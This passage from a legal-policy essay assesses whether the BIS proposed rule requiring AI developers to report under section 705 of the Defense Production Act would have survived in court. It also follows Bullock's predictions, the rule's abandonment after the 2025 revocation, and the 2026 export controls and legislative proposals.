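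BIS's proposed rule removed the second difficulty, because it was an agency regulation, but made the first worse. Even at $1,000 an hour, the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated would cost the whole industry $5 million, which is not a vast sum. The doctrine would be more of a threat if a judge looked at the importance of AI instead of the cost of the reports. But BIS was asking for information about AI models, and would have needed other legal authority to restrict them. Mehra also notes that courts give Presidents more room on national security, as the Supreme Court did in 2018 when it upheld Trump's limits on entry to the country.

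At the hearing, Chilson said that the DPA did not let the President "skip ahead of Congress", which was considering 28 AI bills. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that the current Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them naming post offices, and that Biden had to fill the vacuum. Neither point would matter much in court, because pending bills do not take away any power section 705 gives the President to require the reports, and Congress's failure to act does not give him that power.

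In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. After that, BIS could not have expected a judge to accept its reading of "national defense" or "enforcement or administration" just because it was reasonable. But the Court also recognized that Congress sometimes gives officials discretion, and that judges then decide where that discretion ends and whether the officials reasoned properly within it. Section 705 refers to what is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion", meaning the President's. A judge would therefore probably have decided independently what counts as administering the DPA, then given the executive branch considerable freedom to choose what information it needed to do so. This makes Mehra's argument about "enforcement or administration" more important than it would have been a few years earlier.

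Bullock discussed neither doctrine in footnote 24 or the October post, although both texts appeared after *Loper Bright*. He discussed them in December 2025, in his essay on Trump's order. He wrote that creatively reinterpreting old statutes to give agencies new powers is "much harder to get past a court today" than it was ten years ago. He was referring to the idea that the Federal Communications Commission could regulate AI under a telecommunications law.

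The two positions are consistent because BIS, unlike the Commission, already had an express power to collect the information. But they are in some tension. By Bullock's own account, a permanent reporting duty for AI developers was a new use of an old statute, and a judge who distrusted the Commission's reading might have scrutinized BIS's too. His later remark is a reason to hold the 2024 conclusion a little less firmly, but not to give it up.

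### How confident Bullock was

LawAI's 2024 memo calls the arguments that critics had made publicly by then "legally dubious", but qualifies this with "in this author's opinion". It also says that it was difficult to evaluate whether section 4.2 would survive a lawsuit, because nobody had filed one. In October 2024, Bullock dismissed the criticisms without such caution.

In between, BIS had named section 705 and set out its defense rationale, which was a good reason to be more confident. The leading AI developers had also commented on the proposed rule without objecting to the basic idea of mandatory reporting. Their lack of objection made a lawsuit less likely, since Bullock thought that probably only a company subject to the rule could bring one. But it is not evidence that the rule was legal, because companies often follow rules of doubtful legality when complying is cheaper than suing.

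The October post also contains the milder verdict that it is "much harder to make a reasonable argument" against the rule's legality than against its wisdom. This fits the evidence better. The arguments about emergencies and production that Bullock was answering were weak, but Mehra did not publish her argument about "enforcement or administration" until three months later.

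## What became of the reporting requirement and of Bullock's predictions

In his October 2024 post, Bullock thought that a lawsuit over the reporting requirement was unlikely, that BIS would probably adopt an amended version of its rule soon, and that the requirement was "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped it. No company appears to have sued. But BIS did not finish the rule before President Trump took office, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day.

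### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Bullock based his prediction about lawsuits largely on AI companies' comments to BIS. According to his post, Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of every quarter and to have more time to answer BIS's questions. It also asked BIS to adjust some definitions and to handle the companies' answers securely.

Reporting twice a year instead of quarterly could have deprived BIS of most of its advance notice. Each notice covered the following six months, so quarterly notices would have overlapped. If these six-month notices had been due only on 15 January and 15 July, a run planned for 1 August would first have appeared in the July notice. BIS would then have had 17 days' warning instead of the 108 it would have had from a notice on 15 April, and the company's answers to its questions could have arrived after training had begun.

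OpenAI went further and asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The first limit would have left BIS less free to write its own questions, and the second could have stopped officials from using the reports to make AI policy more generally.

These substantial requests would have narrowed the rule, but Bullock was right that neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself. He found this unsurprising because both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

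### Whether anyone sued

Bullock's other reason for doubting that there would be a lawsuit was that the plaintiff would probably have to be an AI developer subject to the rule. Federal courts generally hear challenges only from people or groups that the government's action has harmed or is about to harm. An advocacy group that trained no large models would have struggled to meet that test, and so would most of the attorneys general who had complained to Raimondo.

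Bullock's view of who could sue was slightly too narrow. The rule also covered owners of large computing clusters, some of whom might not have been developing models, and a trade association can sue on behalf of a member. But an association needs at least one member that could have sued on its own, so Bullock's main point stands. Most of the order's strongest critics would not have had to file reports.

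No one appears to have challenged the requirement in court. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued only for government records, so a complete victory would not have ended the companies' duty to report.

This prediction seems to have been correct, although it was not tested very hard. A company that received the January 2024 survey could have challenged it, but the survey was a one-off. The continuing duty in the proposed rule never took effect, and courts do not normally review a regulation that an agency has only proposed. Companies that accepted the idea in 2024 might have changed their minds after several years of open-ended questions, particularly if BIS had rejected OpenAI's requests.

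### The final rule that BIS did not issue

Bullock last edited his post on 30 October 2024, 19 days after the comment period closed and six days before the presidential election. Biden had 82 days left in office. In that time BIS would have had to consider the comments, revise the rule and publish it.

BIS was able to issue AI rules quickly. In January 2025 it issued the AI diffusion rule, which put worldwide controls on exports of advanced chips and the weights of some AI models. That month it also issued a rule setting up lists of trusted chip designers and service providers, with new reporting requirements for some higher-risk customers. Both were interim final rules, which an agency can put into effect without proposing them first. The reporting rule needed another round of work on the comments, and BIS may have put export controls first.

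The best evidence that BIS never finished the reporting rule under Biden is the Commerce Department's September 2025 regulatory agenda, which lists rules in preparation. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* reproduced the list, which has the AI reporting rule under "Final Rule Stage". Agencies use that heading when their next planned step is to issue a final rule, so BIS had not yet issued one.

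The listing does not mean that Trump's officials wanted to adopt the reporting rule. Export Compliance Daily marked new entries with an asterisk, and this rule had none, so BIS had probably carried it over from an earlier agenda. The same list included the AI diffusion rule under a title that began with "Rescinding", because BIS had already issued that rule and had to rescind it. The reporting rule was still a proposal, which BIS could withdraw or leave unfinished. In December 2025 Bullock still described the requirement as something BIS had "attempted", so the rule had probably gone no further by then.

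Bullock's prediction of an amended rule "in the near future" was therefore wrong. It depended heavily on who won the election. Earlier in the post, he had said that a new administration might scrap the rule, but he left out this caveat when he repeated in his conclusion that BIS was likely to go ahead.

### The revocation and what it left in place

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. The new order contained no argument about the DPA. Trump also told agencies that day to hold back new rules until his appointees had reviewed them.

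Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He made it policy to strengthen America's dominance in AI and told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. The order did not name the reporting rule, but the rule was an obvious candidate for such action because Biden had ordered it and it put new duties on American AI developers.

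Bullock predicted that the requirement would last "unless" the next administration scrapped it, which is more or less what happened. The prediction was literally correct, but mostly because of that exception. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, so in October the chance that the requirement would disappear was roughly the chance that Trump would win.

A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove. Revoking an executive order does not by itself repeal a regulation an agency has issued under a statute, so BIS would have had to repeal the rule separately. But the DPA requires only a 30-day comment period, and a determined administration could have repealed it within months. Reporting requirements that Congress had written into law would have been harder still to remove, because Trump could not have repealed them alone.

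The revocation removed Biden's instruction to the Secretary of Commerce but did not change section 705 or President Obama's 2012 order delegating the DPA's powers. BIS could still send AI developers a mandatory survey without a new presidential order, and a future President could restore the instruction in a few lines. Either step would bring back the legal questions no court has answered, above all whether the results of tests for misuse help the government administer the DPA.

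BIS still runs surveys of other industries. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing organizations about what was holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in the defense industry. There is no sign that BIS has used section 705 on AI developers again.

### The Defense Production Act since 2025

Most of the DPA expired on 30 September 2025. Trump signed the funding law that revived it on 12 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025). The Act now runs only until 11 December 2026.

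H.R. 7688, the pending bill that would extend the DPA to 2031, would not change the core of section 705. In its summary, the Congressional Research Service lists three changes to the information power. The maximum fines for refusing to provide information and for wrongly disclosing it would each rise from $10,000 to $100,000, and the President could no longer use the power to obtain sensitive personal information. None of these changes would have hindered Biden's reporting requirement much.

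The bill would also limit the Title I priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, but it would put no such condition on section 705. This fits Bullock's view that the information power does not depend on an emergency, though an unpassed bill does not determine what the existing law means.

### The 2026 export controls and Bullock's case for legislation

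The Trump administration became more interested in overseeing frontier models after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April 2026. In early June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Because the reviews were voluntary, the government did not need a compulsory power like section 705.

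On 12 June the administration went much further and imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had refused to withdraw the models voluntarily. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users in real time, so it cut off public access to the models everywhere. The Commerce Department fully lifted the controls on 30 June.

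In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that the government had given Anthropic no due process and had relied on "potentially legally questionable authorities" that were not designed for frontier AI. He did not say the controls were illegal. His criticism is compatible with his defense of Biden's order, because section 705 expressly lets the government collect information, and the reporting requirement would not have taken any model off the market.

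That difference also affects who can sue. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, challenged the export controls because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models. A reporting requirement would not have injured Anthropic's customers in a comparable way.

Bullock thought the government had apparently been caught by surprise. Quarterly reports could have given BIS early warning of the models' hacking abilities, although they might well have missed the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the controls. The administration has since developed a broader framework. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) describes it as unpublished, leaving it unclear which models it covers.

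Bullock favors a law written for the purpose. He considers the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft released in June 2026, the best federal framework proposed so far. It would require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. But he opposes the draft as written because it would override state laws on AI development for three years, and he thinks courts would interpret that provision broadly.

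He would support a version that overrode fewer state laws and gave the government stronger powers. In particular, he wants Congress to say clearly what regulators can do when a developer's safety measures prove inadequate. He doubts that an agency could safely fill this gap by reading its rulemaking power broadly, because courts have become skeptical of that approach.

In 2024 Bullock described a law from Congress as something for "an ideal world" and was content for BIS to start without one. By July 2026 he was calling federal legislation an urgent necessity. One of his reasons was that officials need time to build the expertise to regulate AI well. In 2024 he had expected BIS to begin acquiring that expertise from the companies' reports.
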